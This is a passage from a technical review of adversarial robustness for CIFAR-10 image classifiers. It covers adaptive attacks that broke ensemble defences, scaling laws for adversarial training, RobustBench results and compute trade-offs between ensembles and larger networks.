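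Almost all the drop came from better settings for an ordinary attack. Reaching 7% took at most 750 gradient steps per image, fewer than the 1,900 in a full AutoAttack test. The result also supports the earlier suspicion that Deng and Mu's ADP ensemble had been adversarially trained. That ensemble scored 35.5% under AutoAttack at three times this budget.

Two other ensembles also failed. In one, each network predicted part of a code word for the class, and the reported accuracy was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The implementation passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which left the gradients numerically useless. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, targeted each wrong class in turn with five random starts, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

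The third ensemble, *EMPIR*, combined networks with different numerical precision and took a majority vote. A 100-step PGD attack on the networks' averaged probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

### Designing an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, but their case studies suggest a sensible order of work:

1. Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing. If a component has no useful gradient, use a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. If it is random, average the gradient over several draws.
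2. Choose a loss that rises only when the model gets closer to a mistake.
3. Try several step sizes, and keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Restart from several random points, and count an image as broken if any attempt succeeds.
5. Add an attack that works in a different way, such as one that follows the decision boundary or uses no gradients.

Testing with a very large perturbation budget is a quick way to check whether an attack works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The code-word ensemble's reported accuracy at that budget was still almost 40%, so the attack must have failed. The ensemble's developers had taken the graph showing this result as evidence of real robustness.

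The attack used during training needs similar scrutiny. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added a new component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added component makes the training attack fail, the network learns from examples that are too easy.

### What more compute buys standard adversarial training

To judge a defence at equal compute, it helps to know how much standard adversarial training would gain from the extra hours. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this for CIFAR-10 by training WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used PGD-10 with the TRADES loss, and their results fit the relation

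$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the loss on test images, which combines clean and attacked performance. B and E depend on image quality. For perfect images they are 9.89 and 0.48, and for the best generator in the study they work out at about 7.5 and 0.56.

Robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75L. For Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model, with 366 million weights and 500 million training examples, the three terms of L are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack, but the agreement is still very good.

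A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. For language models the factor is usually 6, because a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, each with two operations per weight. The factor is larger here because a training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, and a convolutional network uses each weight at about 145 positions in the image on average. Multiplying 27 by 2 and by 145 gives 7,830, almost exactly the measured factor.

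The number of weights and the number of training images that minimise the loss for a given amount of compute both grow roughly with the square root of that compute. Four times the compute is therefore best used to train a network about twice as large on about twice as many images.

Earlier record-holding models were too large. The previous best model in the study's comparison had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%. With the same compute, a network with 79 million weights and more training images scored 71.59%, and it needs less than a third of the arithmetic per prediction. Halving a network from its ideal size raises the training compute by only about 10%.

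With the best division of compute, the part of the loss above E shrinks by about 8% for each doubling and 24% for each tenfold increase. The gain in robust accuracy depends on the starting point:

| Starting compute | Doubling adds | Tenfold adds |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the largest run | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| The largest run | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |

These figures assume a supply of new images. Someone with only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images would repeat them many times, which the relation doesn't cover.

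### The predicted ceiling

Even with unlimited compute, the relation predicts a robust accuracy of only about 90% with perfect images and about 84% with images from the best generator in the study.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacked images may be one reason for the limit. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best model had got wrong. The team judged 727 invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. If people could label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be about 90.5%.

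The match with the predicted ceiling is striking but could partly be luck. The study had only three human participants, all researchers on the project, and the images were designed to fool a network, not people.

Reaching human-level accuracy by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the compute of the largest run. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but scaling alone would be impractical even if the estimate were far too high.

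### RobustBench standings

RobustBench is a good source of AutoAttack results, but it doesn't compare methods at equal budgets. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries from late 2020, at eight brightness levels:

| Training method | Network | Extra images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 65.87% |
| Large-scale adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 57.14% |
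| PGD, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | No | 53.42% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 53.08% |
| Ensemble of three, with pretraining | ResNet-50 | No | 51.56% |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | No | 49.25% |
| FGSM with random start | ResNet-18 | No | 43.21% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | No | 41.44% |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | No | 38.50% |

Extra images helped most, adding almost nine points with the same architecture. The three-network ensemble was only 2.3 points ahead of a single ResNet-50, and the pretraining may account for some of that gap.

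The list also gives MMA's AutoAttack result, which was missing from the comparison with TRADES. MMA scores almost 12 points lower than TRADES, though its network is much smaller. For L2 perturbations of length 0.5, MMA scored 66.09%, while early-stopped PGD reached 67.68% with a ResNet-18. MMA's extra computation therefore doesn't seem to improve robustness at a known budget.

By 2024 the best score had risen to 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues then set a new record of 73.71%. Pan and Yao warn that the top entries now rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. Their own 2025 work suggests that some of these images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. The FastAT Benchmark bans extra images for this reason, so its results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

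### Time and memory by method

The table gives each method's training time and memory as multiples of those for ordinary training of one network for the same number of epochs. "Derived" means the figure comes from counting passes or stored activations.

| Method | Cost multiple | Memory multiple | What drives the cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 7.7 | 1 | Ten attack steps, which reuse the same memory | Derived; measured times were 6.2 to 6.7 |
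| One-step training, such as N-FGSM | 1.7 | 1 | One attack step | Derived; measured memory matches PGD |
| Margin regulariser, AMM | 6 to 14 | 2 to 4 | Differentiating through every DeepFool step | Measured |
| Margin training, MMA | 12 | 1 to 2 | PGD-10 plus a search for the boundary | Derived |
| Five networks with PGD-10 | 38 | 1 if separate, 5 if joint | Number of networks, and whether one attack targets them all | Derived |
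| Five heads with PGD-10 | 18 | 1.6 | Share of the network that each head copies | Derived |
| Sinkhorn training with PGD-7 | 6.7 | 2 | The PGD attack, and updating on clean and attacked images together | Derived |
| Wasserstein classifier | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1, plus about 0.5 GB | Keeping the weights orthogonal | Lower time measured, the rest derived |

Tuning and longer schedules can change how the methods rank. Sinkhorn training used twice as many epochs as standard adversarial training on the larger network, which raises its multiple to 13. The Wasserstein classifier is either the fastest method per epoch or second only to one-step training, but it may need many more epochs.

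### Five networks or one larger network?

Suppose a team has 200 GPU-hours on V100s and wants a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Gupta and colleagues' timing gives about 29 GPU-hours for one PGD-10 run with a WideResNet-28-10, and the earlier estimate gives about 8 for an AutoAttack test. With five times that training compute, the team could choose any of these plans:

| Plan | Training hours | Test hours | Activation memory | Arithmetic per prediction |
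|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five WideResNet-28-10s, attacked jointly | 147 | 42 | 12 GB | 5 |
| One WideResNet-28-22 | 142 | 41 | 5.2 GB | 4.8 |
| One WideResNet-28-10, five times as many images | 147 | 8 | 2.3 GB | 1 |

The second network is 2.2 times as wide as the original, so it needs about 4.8 times the arithmetic but only 2.2 times the activation memory. The first two plans leave between 11 and 17 hours, which is not enough for one full tuning run.

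The wider network should gain about 2.4 points over a single WideResNet-28-10, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' relation. Increasing the original network's training set of 7.75 million generated images fivefold should gain about 4.6 points. The 4.6-point estimate is probably optimistic, because small networks gained less from very large datasets than the relation predicts.

The evidence for the ensemble is harder to interpret. Grefenstette and colleagues' jointly trained pair beat a larger single network by five points, but adding two more networks didn't help, so most of the budget for training five networks would probably be wasted. Nobody has shown that the pair would keep its lead with early stopping and weight averaging.

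The strongest evidence for using five networks comes from boosting small ones. On ImageNet at 8/255, Abernethy and colleagues' five ResNet-32s reached 14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 11% for one ResNet-50. Five ResNet-20s reached 12.2%, but at 4/255 they were four points behind the ResNet-50. The comparison doesn't include AutoAttack, and the single network didn't get the training time that the ensembles saved.

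If the team can generate good images, the third plan is the best choice. It has the largest predicted gain among the single networks and adds no computation to each prediction. Without extra images, the team should train a joint pair and compare it with one WideResNet-28-14, which needs about the same amount of arithmetic. Training and testing both options would take about 150 hours, leaving enough of the budget for a tuning run on a single WideResNet-28-10.
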